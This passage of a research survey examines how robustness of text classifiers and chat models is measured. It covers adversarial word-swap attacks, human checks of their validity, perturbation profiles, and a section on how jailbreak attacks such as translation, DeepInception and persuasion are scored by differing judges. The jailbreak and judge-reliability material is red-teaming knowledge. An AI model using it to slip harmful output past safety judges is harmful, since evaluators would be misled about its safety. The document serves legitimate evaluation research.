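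This also explained why TextFooler had seemed to improve on the genetic attack. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, but it accepted word swaps at a similarity of 0.5, while the genetic attack required 0.75. Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same filters and ran them on short film reviews. The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler's, both with TextFooler's loose filters (95.0% against 91.1%) and with strict ones (12.0% against 10.6%). It needed over 40 times as many queries, so TextFooler was a real advance in speed, but its higher success rate came from accepting worse substitutes. Anyone competing on success rate alone can get the same kind of gain by loosening a filter.

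### How many successes are valid depends on the question

A year later, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached a much harsher verdict in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They studied TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which also uses BERT to propose replacement words. Online workers rated whether single word swaps preserved meaning on a scale from 1 to 7, where 5 meant "somewhat agree". For each attack, they rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 within 11 words of the text. TextFooler did best in context, with an average of 3.47, but only 24% of its swaps scored above 5. PWWS averaged 3.83 without context and 2.70 with it, because WordNet often supplied a synonym for the wrong sense of the word.

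Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call a success valid only if every swap in it is valid, and they estimate

share of valid successes ≈ sum over i of p(i) × qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successes with i swapped words and q is the share of swaps that people accept. With q = 0.24, a success with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid, and a success with three swaps has a 1.4% chance. The estimate comes to about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is where the paper gets its claim that 96% to 99% of successes do not preserve meaning.

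The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues admit is untrue. They argue that the real share is probably lower, since readers are less forgiving of a text with several changes. It could also be higher, because acceptable swaps may cluster in certain texts, just as a model's failures cluster in certain reviews, and multiplying averages would then give too low a figure. If all of TextFooler's acceptable swaps fell in the same texts, about a quarter of its successes would be valid.

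Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked many more people a looser question. They noted that the original human checks used only two participants for TextFooler, three for BERT-Attack and six for PWWS. Their survey of 378 adults covered nine word-swapping attacks and over 3,000 texts of at most 50 words, from three collections of film and business reviews. Participants first saw texts one at a time, without the originals, and said whether each was positive or negative.

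Participants gave altered texts the original label 71.86% of the time. The paper presents the other 28% as texts whose meaning had changed for readers, but participants also disagreed with the label on 11% of the untouched texts, so the attacks account for roughly 17 points of the disagreement. Agreement varied considerably between attacks. It was 55.4% on BAE's texts, barely better than guessing, and 85.9% on TextFooler's, not significantly different from the 88.78% on the originals.

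Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, checked whether successful attacks kept the meaning of the text. Five annotators with native or near-native English rated how similar the original and altered texts were in meaning, from 1 to 4, and a success counted as real if the average was at least 2.5. Against RoBERTa classifiers, TextFooler's success rate fell from 96.4% to a "real" rate of 41.5% on short film reviews, and from 90.5% to 7.2% on Yelp reviews. This means about 43% of the successes on film reviews and 8% of those on Yelp reviews passed the check.

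| Study | What people had to accept | Share of TextFooler's output that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Every swapped word preserves the meaning | about 4% (estimate) |
| Herel and colleagues, Yelp reviews | The two texts have a similar meaning | 8% |
| Herel and colleagues, short film reviews | The two texts have a similar meaning | 43% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | The altered text, read alone, has the original label | 86% |

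The datasets and target models differ, but much of this spread must come from the question participants were asked. Morris and colleagues had warned that people asked whether two texts are "similar" tend to say yes when only a few words differ, even if those words reverse the meaning. The figures of Herel and colleagues are therefore generous, if anything. The survey of Dyrmishi and colleagues is generous for a different reason. A reader who can't make sense of a text and has to choose between two labels will pick the original one half the time.

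If a company only sorts reviews into positive and negative, an attack on its classifier has to preserve a review's sentiment but not its exact meaning. By that standard, most of TextFooler's successes were probably real classifier errors, and the claim that 96% were worthless is too strong. BAE's successes look bad whether the standard is preserving sentiment or preserving exact meaning.

Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked participants whether texts looked computer-altered. Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. Such suspicion matters more for fake news than for abuse, for the reasons given earlier. Participants also knew that some texts were altered, a warning that readers of ordinary reviews don't get.

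### Does a lighter change mean a valid one?

To support their premise that many successes are invalid, Chen and colleagues had annotators assess texts from three published attacks. They found that only 25.5% of the texts from a BERT-based attack, 20.0% from a synonym attack and 31.5% from a typo attack were valid.

A more detailed annotation tested their proposed remedy of trusting lightly altered texts more. For each kind of change and each perturbation degree, three annotators looked at 50 successful samples and voted on whether each was valid. They saw the original text, its label and the altered version. They applied the definition of validity given earlier and also rejected anything hard to understand, which is stricter than asking readers for a label. The table gives the percentage of valid samples for most kinds of change. Phonetic changes respell a word by its sound, such as "wotch"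 for "watch", and contextual changes use words that a language model proposes to fit the sentence.

| Kind of change | Degree 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, as attackers make them | 96 | 94 | 26 | 6 | 2 |
| Typos, as ordinary users make them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 | 64 |
| Phonetic, as attackers make them | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 |
| Synonym | 44 | 32 | 20 | 14 | 14 |
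| Contextual | 46 | 44 | 32 | 20 | 6 |
| Inflection (word endings) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Syntax | – | 28 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Distracting addition | 98 | 94 | 94 | 82 | 64 |

Within each row, validity falls or stays the same as the degree of change increases, as Chen and colleagues expected. Degree is a poor guide to validity when comparing different rows. Only 44% of synonym changes are valid at a degree of 0.05, while 98% of phonetic changes are still valid at 0.8. With 50 samples per cell, a gap of a few points could be chance, but this one is far too large for that.

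Validity differs between kinds of change partly because the degree of change is measured in different units. But synonym and inflection changes are both measured by the share of words changed, and at a degree of 0.8, synonym changes are 14% valid and inflection changes 98%. Even at a degree of 0.05, which is one changed word in a 20-word review, synonym changes were invalid more often than not.

The weighted score described earlier gives the lightest changes the most weight. It therefore emphasizes failures from light synonym changes, which are mostly invalid, and plays down heavy phonetic changes, which are nearly all valid. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the degree of change and whether readers kept the original label, although people found heavily altered texts more suspicious. Their question was looser and they pooled nine attacks, so the two results don't directly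 contradict each other, but neither supports using the degree of change as a general measure of validity.

The problem also affects the advice that the framework is meant to give. Chen and colleagues conclude from RoBERTa-base's profile on film reviews that the model often fails on unusual sentence structures and that developers should improve its grasp of syntax. But only 28% of the sampled syntax failures were valid at the lightest degree they annotated, and 6% at the next. Their example of a syntax change turns a sentence about a playful comedy into "In my eyes will be a witty, sweet romantic comedy." The program that rewrote the sentences may account for much of the model's apparent weakness.

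Chen and colleagues compared the degree with three other automatic filters, based on grammar errors, sentence similarity and perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). Across their mixed set of changes, all three tracked the annotators' judgements less well than the degree did. Hauser and colleagues had found a strong link between similarity and validity, but they looked only at word swaps. A filter may therefore work for one kind of change but not for a mixture, which is the argument Chen's team made against a single threshold.

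Sentence similarity scores can also fail to detect a reversed meaning. Herel and colleagues tested the encoder that TextFooler uses to turn sentences into lists of numbers for comparison. Compared with "This movie is so good", "This movie is so bad" scored 0.90 and "This movie is so tasty" scored 0.89. Such encoders learn largely from the contexts in which words appear, and opposites appear in much the same contexts.

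Because the kinds of change differ, Chen and colleagues suggest using the annotation scores as weights. Inflections would then count almost equally at every degree, and synonyms mainly at the low ones. This is a clear improvement, but weights that add up to one would hide that most synonym failures are invalid at every degree, so a developer would also need to see the validity figure. For example, if a model fails on 50 of 100 reviews and 44% of those failures are valid, people have confirmed 22 failures. Annotation also takes considerable work. The full annotation, which included three kinds of change that the table omits, covered 2,700 texts with three votes on each, and a model that fails on different texts may need new annotation.

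### What an invalid success leaves open

The 22 confirmed failures are a lower limit, because an attack usually stops at the first text that flips the label. If that text is invalid, the attack might have found a valid one by searching further.

Herel and colleagues showed how much this can matter. They replaced TextFooler's sentence encoder with one that combines seven classifiers trained on labelled text. On the comedy of errors above, it scores "bad" at 0.63 and "tasty" at 0.95. With this filter the search could no longer settle so easily for reversed meanings. On short film reviews the ordinary success rate fell from 96.4% to 89.0%, but the real rate rose from 41.5% to 61.4%. On Yelp reviews the real rate went from 7.2% to 36.7%. Someone who had thrown out the invalid texts and read 7.2% as the model's true weakness would have been wrong by a factor of five. (The new encoder had some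 help, since its training data included Yelp reviews and film reviews.)

The same caution applies to the low success rates that Morris and colleagues obtained with strict filters. They concluded that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Hauser and colleagues agreed with this conclusion but objected to the filters, because thresholds as high as 0.9 and 0.98 also discard many swaps that people accept. Some failures that passed the filters were also plain errors, such as BERT switching its prediction from negative to positive when "Skip the film" became "Skip the films". A model that withstands synonym swaps may still fail on paraphrases, a question that Morris and colleagues left open.

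Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on texts with randomly swapped words, and at test time combined its answers on eight randomly altered copies of each text. TextFooler's success rate on news articles fell from 85.0% to 3.9%, while accuracy on unaltered articles fell by less than a percentage point. This result can support either side. Hauser and colleagues take it to mean that the attacks had mostly been feeding the model strange data. But a developer whose users write strangely would want the defence whether or not the original attack texts kept their meaning.

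### When a judge decides

With chat models, a success is whatever the judge accepts. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with the same 50 requests, and scored the results in three ways. The first was keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They also used a classifier trained on human preferences, and a larger Qwen3 model that followed the written instructions of StrongREJECT, a published scoring scheme. This model judge decides whether the answer is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

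score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, s is specificity and c is how convincing the answer is. A success needs more than 0.5. An answer with two middling ratings of 3 scores exactly 0.5 and fails.

The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0 | 62.7 | 2.7 |
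| DeepInception | 66.0 | 0.0 | 37.3 |
| Persuasion | 62.0 | 6.7 | 52.7 |
| Average of all eight | 68.3 | 20.0 | 26.8 |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under keyword matching and the classifier, but last under the Qwen3 judge. The team read the 50 final answers that Vicuna gave to the translation attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal phrase, but they don't help anyone carry out the request.

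Keyword matching is clearly wrong in those cases, but it is less clear which of the other two judges to believe. The classifier is far more lenient than Qwen3 on translation and far stricter on DeepInception and persuasion, so neither is consistently the stricter judge. They may apply different standards, or one may make more mistakes on certain styles of answer. The methods also differed in how they chose which answer to count when an attack produced several. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual answers, and they acknowledge that disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. Qwen3 had also helped write the persuasion prompts that it later judged, which may have favoured that attack.

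The team also sent each request to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times. Every request was counted as successful at least once under keyword matching, compared with 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One of the researchers put the figure at about 42% after an informal reading. Some of the answers counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request. Still, even by the lowest figure, repeating them unchanged worked for about two requests in five.

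Another ranking reversed when the number of allowed attempts changed. On Vicuna, under the Qwen3 judge, DeepInception scored 32% with one answer per request, and a method that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25. When both could produce at most five answers, DeepInception scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The reversal can't be attributed to the limit on answers alone, because the rewriting method also went from five starting points to one. Nobody repeated the full experiment, so the exact size of the change is uncertain.

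### Successes that do not repeat

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, tested how many attacks still count as successful when the judge evaluates them more than once. They ran four attacks on five open models and applied the "all K" rule described earlier to the judge's verdicts. Going from one evaluation to ten lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For example, the PAIR attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%.

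The experiment suggests that the inconsistency came from the judge, not from models that answered once and then refused. A judge that is a language model has a temperature, a setting for how randomly it picks its words, so it can give different verdicts on the same answer. When Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to zero, ten evaluations gave the same success rate as one. At a temperature of 1, using ten evaluations lowered the rate by up to 54 points, from 86% to 32%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same when the number of evaluations changed, so one evaluation may be enough for a tester who only wants to know which attack is stronger.

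Setting the temperature to zero makes a result repeatable but not necessarily correct, since a judge that misclassifies a translated request as a harmful answer will do so every time. The study used only two judges, both from Meta's Llama Guard family, and models with fairly weak safety training. The sample may also have been very small, since one passage gives its size as ten prompts, although the appendix calculates margins of error for 1,000.

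### Checking the judge against people

Checking whether a judge is right requires answers labelled by hand. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested judges against 596 answers that people had already labelled for HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. HarmBench's own classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974. Three general language models acting as judges had similar or better precision, from 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65.

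Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the success rate measured by an automated judge to the rate based on human labels. For every 100 answers that people called harmful, the classifier flagged about 117 answers in total, while the model judge with the lowest recall flagged 6 or 7. A developer who used that judge would conclude that the model being tested was almost perfectly safe.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied the opposite error on a larger scale. They ran five attacks on four open models and used an automatic judge to flag successes. People then labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers on a five-point scale from refusal to full compliance, and anything from partial compliance upwards counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, so nearly four in five were false alarms. (The paper swaps the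 two percentages, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) The standard for harm was not especially strict, since an answer with useless or mistaken instructions still counted as harmful if it was an attempt to comply.

The team then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of these answers and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. This selection was harder to judge than answers in ordinary use, because one judge had already accepted every answer in it as a successful attack, rightly or wrongly, so the easy refusals were missing. But these are the answers that make up a published success rate. False alarms helped some attacks more than others, especially Best-of-N, which may try 10,000 variants of a request. This matches the earlier arithmetic, which predicts that errors build up over many attempts.

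As a remedy, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies each success rate by the judge's precision. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge missed, and Gao found judges that missed most harmful answers. Gao therefore recommends also reporting recall, which requires labeling answers that the judge passed as safe. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, and people confirm 90% of the flagged ones but also find that 5% of the other 900 are harmful. Correcting for precision alone gives a success rate of 9%, while also counting the missed answers gives 13.5%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* doesn't label the answers passed as safe because nearly all of them are refusals, which makes the work tedious.

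## Experiments that give the same models many kinds of test

An attack's success rate measures robustness only to that kind of attack, even if every success is judged correctly. The first premise of the model-centric argument is that another kind of attack would have exposed a different weakness. Researchers can check this premise by running many kinds of test on the same models and comparing the scores.

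### How RobTest builds a profile

Chen and colleagues built their toolkit, RobTest, around eight robustness dimensions at three levels of a text.

| Level | Dimension | What the program does | Whose writing it imitates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Typo | Deletes, inserts, replaces, swaps or repeats a character | Ordinary users and attackers |
| Character | Glyph | Uses characters that look similar, as in "ŝmârt" | Ordinary users and attackers |
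| Character | Phonetic | Respells a word by its sound | Ordinary users and attackers |
| Word | Synonym | Takes synonyms from WordNet or HowNet, another lexical database | Ordinary users |
| Word | Contextual | Uses words that a language model proposes for the context | Ordinary users |
| Word | Inflection | Changes word endings | Ordinary users |
| Sentence | Syntax | Rewrites the sentence in another grammatical pattern | Ordinary users |
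| Sentence | Distraction | Appends an irrelevant sentence | Attackers |

The last column corresponds to the tags "general" and "malicious". The three character dimensions have both tags, and RobTest runs them differently for each, so the eight dimensions produce eleven tests. RobTest alters at most one character in a word when it imitates ordinary users, but may alter several when it imitates attackers.

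The tester next chooses how much access RobTest has to the model. In the rule-based setting, RobTest alters the text without using any information from the model. In the score-based setting, it first hides each word in turn, records how far the model's confidence falls, and then mainly changes the words that caused the largest drops. A third setting uses gradients to find those words, but Chen and colleagues left it out of the main experiments because gradients brought no advantage in pilot tests.

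RobTest then generates altered texts at several perturbation degrees, runs the model on them, and calculates a worst-case and an average-case score at each degree. It combines the scores across degrees with the weighted formula described earlier. The report has a page for each test, with the scores at every degree, and a radar chart of the final score for each dimension, where a weak dimension appears as a dent in the outline. Developers can then use RobTest to generate more texts of the kind the model handles poorly for retraining.

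### What the demonstration found

Chen and colleagues tried this on RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. The tasks were to classify short film reviews by sentiment, sort news articles by topic and detect toxic comments. They drew 1,000 texts from each dataset and made at least 100 variants of each text at each degree, so each point on a curve is based on at least 100,000 altered texts.

The scores differed substantially between dimensions. Across the dimensions, as in the typo figures given earlier, score-based changes lowered the average score more, while rule-based changes lowered the worst-case score more. A developer who tested with only one kind of change would therefore get too favourable a result on one of the two scores.

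In the report's test of malicious typos in film reviews, RoBERTa-base copes with the lightest typos on average, but its worst-case score drops sharply. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker who tries a little longer will succeed. The radar chart shows that the model is weak on syntax and on malicious character changes. The advice to developers about syntax relies on failures that the annotations showed to be mostly invalid. Because of the weakness on character changes, Chen and colleagues advise against using the model for security work such as hate-speech detection.

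The warning about security work has better support, since light character changes are nearly always valid, but it comes from a classifier of film reviews. Someone building a hate-speech filter would learn more from the report on toxic comments. Chen and colleagues measured the models and explained what readers should conclude, but no practitioners took part in the study, so nobody knows whether developers would make better decisions with the report than with only a success rate.

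The demonstration also can't show that anyone needs separate scores to choose between models. RoBERTa-large did better than RoBERTa-base on every dimension, so any one of the attacks would have led to the same choice. One model's scores may also differ because some tests are harsher than others. A ranking that changed from one test to the next would be stronger evidence, and that requires more than two models.

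### Nineteen models and several kinds of test

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, fine-tuned 19 models for specific tasks. The models ranged from 60 million to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). These models are now outdated, but few studies have put the same models through such different tests.

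They first looked at out-of-domain data, meaning test texts from a different source than the training texts. From 177 papers published between 2020 and 2022, they collected the pairs of training and test sets that robustness researchers were using. On 14 of these pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on test data from its training source and lost no more than 3% on data from the other source, so those pairs were no longer informative. Other pairs remained hard, as did many challenge sets, whose items are deliberately difficult. On the hardest round of ANLI, a set that people wrote to trick models, the best model scored 49.6%, 42.5 points below its score on ordinary test data. Sentiment classifiers, however, had almost no trouble with their challenge sets.

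The next test used checklists, a method borrowed from software testing that breaks a task into small skills. The checklist for deciding whether two questions mean the same thing had 53 tests. Some contained simple items that any competent model should get right, and others made a change that should either preserve or alter the answer. All 19 models scored above 89% on the standard test set, but their checklist accuracy went as low as 51%. On seven of the tests, no model scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, though the gains levelled off, and on several tests a step up in size reduced accuracy by 10%.

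Contrast sets are groups of nearly identical items with different correct answers, such as "I would watch it again" and "I would never watch it again". A model gets credit for a group only if it answers every item correctly. Training all 19 models on every dataset would have meant 570 training runs, so Gupta and colleagues mainly prompted one model, Google's Flan-T5-11B, with a few examples. It did much better on the original items than on complete groups. Asking it to reason step by step did not improve its group score on any dataset.

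The usual attacks test only whether a model changes its answer when it shouldn't, so they can't detect a model that keeps its answer when it should change it. A contrast set can detect both failures. A classifier that labelled every review positive would have an attack success rate of zero, because no alteration could flip its answer, but it would fail every group in the contrast set that contained a negative review.

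### A success rate with two more conditions

Gupta and colleagues also tested their models with five attacks, including TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and proposed a stricter formula:

corrected ASR = (items classified correctly before the attack whose altered text is misclassified, keeps its correct label and gets past a detector) / (items classified correctly before the attack).

The detector was a BERT classifier trained to tell original texts from TextFooler's altered versions. GPT-4, a chat model from OpenAI, checked whether the correct label had changed. TextFooler's success rate fell the most, from 94.9% to 6% against GPT2-XL on MNLI, the sentence-inference dataset. DeepWordBug, which alters characters, lost the least on MNLI, but it still succeeded on 51.5% fewer examples than the usual formula indicates.

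One condition excludes attacks that changed the correct label, since the classifier made no error in those cases. The other excludes attacks caught by a separate detector, even though they may have found real errors in the classifier. By GPT-4's judgment, TextFooler and two other attacks changed the correct label of about 40% of MNLI items on average. Excluding those items would lower a 95% success rate to about 55%, so the detector was probably responsible for at least half of the fall to 6%. The 6% figure is therefore not relevant to a developer who has no such detector.

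The 6% itself is also open to doubt. Gupta and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 got about 10% to 20% of the labels wrong. With 100 items per test, that could mean 10 to 20 wrong verdicts, more than the number of successes that remained (although errors on texts that the detector had caught anyway would make no difference). The attacks searched only for texts that fool the classifier, but an attacker who knew about the detector could search for texts that fool both. TextFooler had also supplied the detector's training examples, so the 6% comes from the case that most favours the defence.

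A detector that flagged every text would reduce the success rate to zero under this formula, so Gupta and colleagues also report false alarm rates, which were 0.8% on news articles and 6.6% on MNLI for ordinary test data. The detector also caught many of DeepWordBug's misspelled texts without having been trained on them, so it might block many honest users who misspell words.

### The tests that matter depend on the task

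*FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to chat models. It applies 17 tests, ranging from spelling to dialect, to six tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o made the changes to the text. For the four classification tasks, paid annotators rejected changes that were faulty or made the text disfluent, then chose the correct label without seeing the original one. For the other two tasks, the researchers checked the answers themselves. This left about 100 altered items for each test on each task. The models tested included fine-tuned ones such as BERT, chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem before answering.

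The score is the percentage of items on which the model went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, after the change. The table gives the average score across the models for some of the tests.

| Change | Finding names in a text | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | School mathematics | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
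| Active to passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Names and things from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Singlish (Singapore's creole English) | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

The passive voice had little effect on answers in school mathematics but disrupted more than a quarter of those about pronouns. How a model handled the passive in one task did not predict how it would handle it in another. Negation was a problem in three of the four tasks. In mathematics, adding "not" often changes the correct answer, and the models tended to miss the change, which is the same kind of failure that contrast sets detect. Otmakhova and colleagues attribute it to memorisation.

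These figures count improvements as instability. The 25.8 for regional names is the highest in the first column, but in most of those cases the models found the unfamiliar names more easily than the original ones. Otmakhova and colleagues include improvements on purpose, since a model that gets an item right only after a rewording still depends on the wording. But a developer deciding what to repair would want improvements and declines reported separately.

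Randomness can also raise the score. If a model gets each item right 95% of the time and its errors are random, two runs on the same texts will disagree on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the items. Many scores in the table are below 9.5%. Running each model twice on the original texts would show how much of its score comes from randomness.

Larger size helped only with some changes. On school mathematics, the average over all the tests fell from 10.8 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 4.2 for the 70-billion version, and was 5.5 for the 405-billion version. The figure for negation was 17 or more for all three. Telling GPT-5 that a text had been altered, and how, brought no consistent improvement.

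### Models change places from one test to the next

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison that was not possible with two RoBERTa models. It alters the questions of widely used benchmarks in four ways: introducing typos and spacing errors, padding the prompt with stray characters such as quotation marks and newlines, adding context such as a persona or an emotional phrase, and having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many percentage points five of the eight models lost on average across six multiple-choice benchmarks under the most damaging change of each type.

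| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Of all eight models, GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrasing, so a tester who used only one of these tests would rank it either first or last for robustness. The models lost similar amounts from typos, the most familiar test, but their losses from padding ranged from under 1 point to over 21. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases.

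Comparing models within a column is safer than comparing columns. Each figure is for the worst change of its type, so a type that includes more changes has more chances to produce a large loss.

*Brittlebench* also summarises each model in one number, called brittleness. Using the earlier notation, where pᵢ is the share of item i's variants that the model gets wrong and p̄ is the average of these shares, brittleness on one benchmark is

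brittleness = [ average over all i of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ] / [ p̄(1 − p̄) ].

Brittleness is the share of the total variance in right and wrong answers that comes from differences between variants of the same item. For some models it reached about half. It distinguishes scattered failures from concentrated ones but doesn't measure how many there are, so anyone who uses it also needs the accuracy. Model A from the earlier example, which is wrong on 2% of every sentence's variants, has a brittleness of 100%, and so does model B, which is wrong on 60%. Model C, which always fails on the same 5% of sentences, has a brittleness of zero.

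Similar evidence exists for embedding models, such as the sentence encoder in TextFooler's filter. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) reports that changing the language of the texts changed the models' ranking most on the English tasks, while changing the length of the texts changed it most on the multilingual tasks.

### A smaller loss does not make a better model

The most relevant study for a developer choosing a model is *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, by Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026). Intent classification turns a request such as "Set an alarm for 7am" into a command that software can carry out. They compared 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters, all of which a company can download and run itself. To test robustness, they altered 500 requests to a voice assistant in four ways: adding typos, converting the text to lower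 case, removing punctuation and swapping neighbouring words. They focused on the 28 models that had classified more than 30% of the original requests correctly.

Typos did by far the most damage, and some models lost much more accuracy to them than others. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the best score on clean requests, 71.8%, but dropped 11.7 points when requests contained typos. The closely related Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct dropped only 1.3 points. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that accuracy on clean text does not predict robustness to typos, and they recommend Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct where users make many typos.

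The recommendation doesn't quite follow, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started from a clean score of only 62.4%. With typos, the two models score about 61.1% and 60.1%, a difference of five requests out of 500. If a share t of real requests contains typos like those in the test, the accuracies are

Qwen2-7B-Instruct: 71.8 − 11.7t

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: 62.4 − 1.3t.

The two are equal at t = 9.4/10.4, or about 0.9. On these figures, the supposedly fragile model is the better choice unless more than about nine in ten requests contain typos. A developer therefore needs to know the size of the loss, the score after the change, and roughly how often such inputs arrive.

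The size of the loss is uncertain too. Ganesh and colleagues introduced typos using only one random seed (the number that determines which typos the program makes and in which words), and they caution against generalizing from the result. Even on the clean requests, the differences among the top five models were not statistically significant.

All 28 models lost 0.0 points on the lower-case test, most likely because the requests were already in lower case and the test changed nothing. In a profile, this would look like perfect robustness.

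### Two typo tests can give different answers

Programs can produce the same kind of change in different ways. For *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote a typo generator that imitates how people type. It replaces a letter with a neighbouring key on the keyboard for that language, swaps two letters only if different hands type them, and picks long words more often. It leaves numbers alone, since a mistyped number could change the answer to a problem. People judged 10 out of 15 English sentences with these typos to be natural, compared with about 5 out of 15 from a simple generator that ignores the keyboard.

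Zhao and colleagues used it to test 18 open models in 12 languages. Typos did fairly little harm to the models' ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but badly hurt their performance in mathematics. They then compared three sources of typos on one small Gemma model from Google, in four languages. The third source, a collection of real corrections from Wikipedia's edit history, includes some replacements of whole words. The table shows the model's accuracy in per cent. The typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words.

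| Source of typos | Mathematics, rate 10% | Mathematics, rate 70% | Sentence inference, rate 10% | Sentence inference, rate 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple generator | 46.9 | 12.0 | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Wikipedia corrections | 53.3 | 16.4 | 57.7 | 38.8 |
| Keyboard generator | 53.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 43.2 |

At the higher rate, the model solves three times as many mathematics problems with keyboard typos as with simple ones. All three tests could appear on a radar chart as "typos, 70%". Zhao and colleagues suggest that models do better with realistic typos because they saw similar ones in training. If the other sources also garbled numbers, that would explain part of the gap in mathematics, and some of the failures would be invalid.

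Robustness also varies by language. At a typo rate of 10%, the Gemma models did 2% better in English and 12% worse in Russian, relative to their performance without typos. The Qwen models lost 17.5% in Bengali. A company that serves several countries would miss these losses if it profiled its models only in English.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tests a different and heavier kind of change. To discourage cheating in online exams, it inserts invisible characters after every character of a question. A student sees the normal text, but a chatbot also receives the hidden characters when the student pastes the question into it. With one hidden character after each visible one, accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 94.4% to 88.5% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-Reasoner, but from 95.6% to 57.5% for a Qwen3 model with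 30 billion parameters. With three hidden characters, accuracy was 70.6% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 2.2% for the Qwen3 model. Models from the Llama family largely failed on the altered questions.

Small details of the noise had large effects. When the researchers inserted a visible letter "A" instead, the Qwen3 model did worse with one "A" after each character than with two. Zhuo and colleagues traced this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces before the model processes it. The tokenizer was merging the single "A" with its neighbours, and when they forced it to treat each character separately, the anomaly disappeared. Some of the weakness was easy to repair. Instructing the Qwen3 model to remove the noise first increased its accuracy with one hidden character from 57.5% to 72.8%.

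RobTest's weighted score would give very little weight to inserting an invisible character after every character in a text, because the perturbation degree is 100%. Yet a spammer could use this change against a filter today, and human readers would see no difference.

### Why studies disagree about the worst kind of change

Otmakhova and colleagues conclude that fluent rewording usually does more harm than corrupted spelling. Romanou and colleagues found the opposite, with large losses from typos and almost none from paraphrasing in most models. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of rewording separately, using 23 models and MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. Synonyms lowered scores by 7.72 points on average, while changes of sentence structure lowered them by only 1.64.

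Some of the disagreement arises because the studies use different scores. Suppose a model is tested on 100 items, and changing their sentence structure makes it fail on 10 that it had right and succeed on 8 that it had wrong. Kostić and colleagues report the loss in accuracy, which would be 2 points. Otmakhova and colleagues report an instability score, which counts both kinds of change and would be 18. Both scores are correct, but changes in syntax look harmless under the first and like a serious problem under the second.

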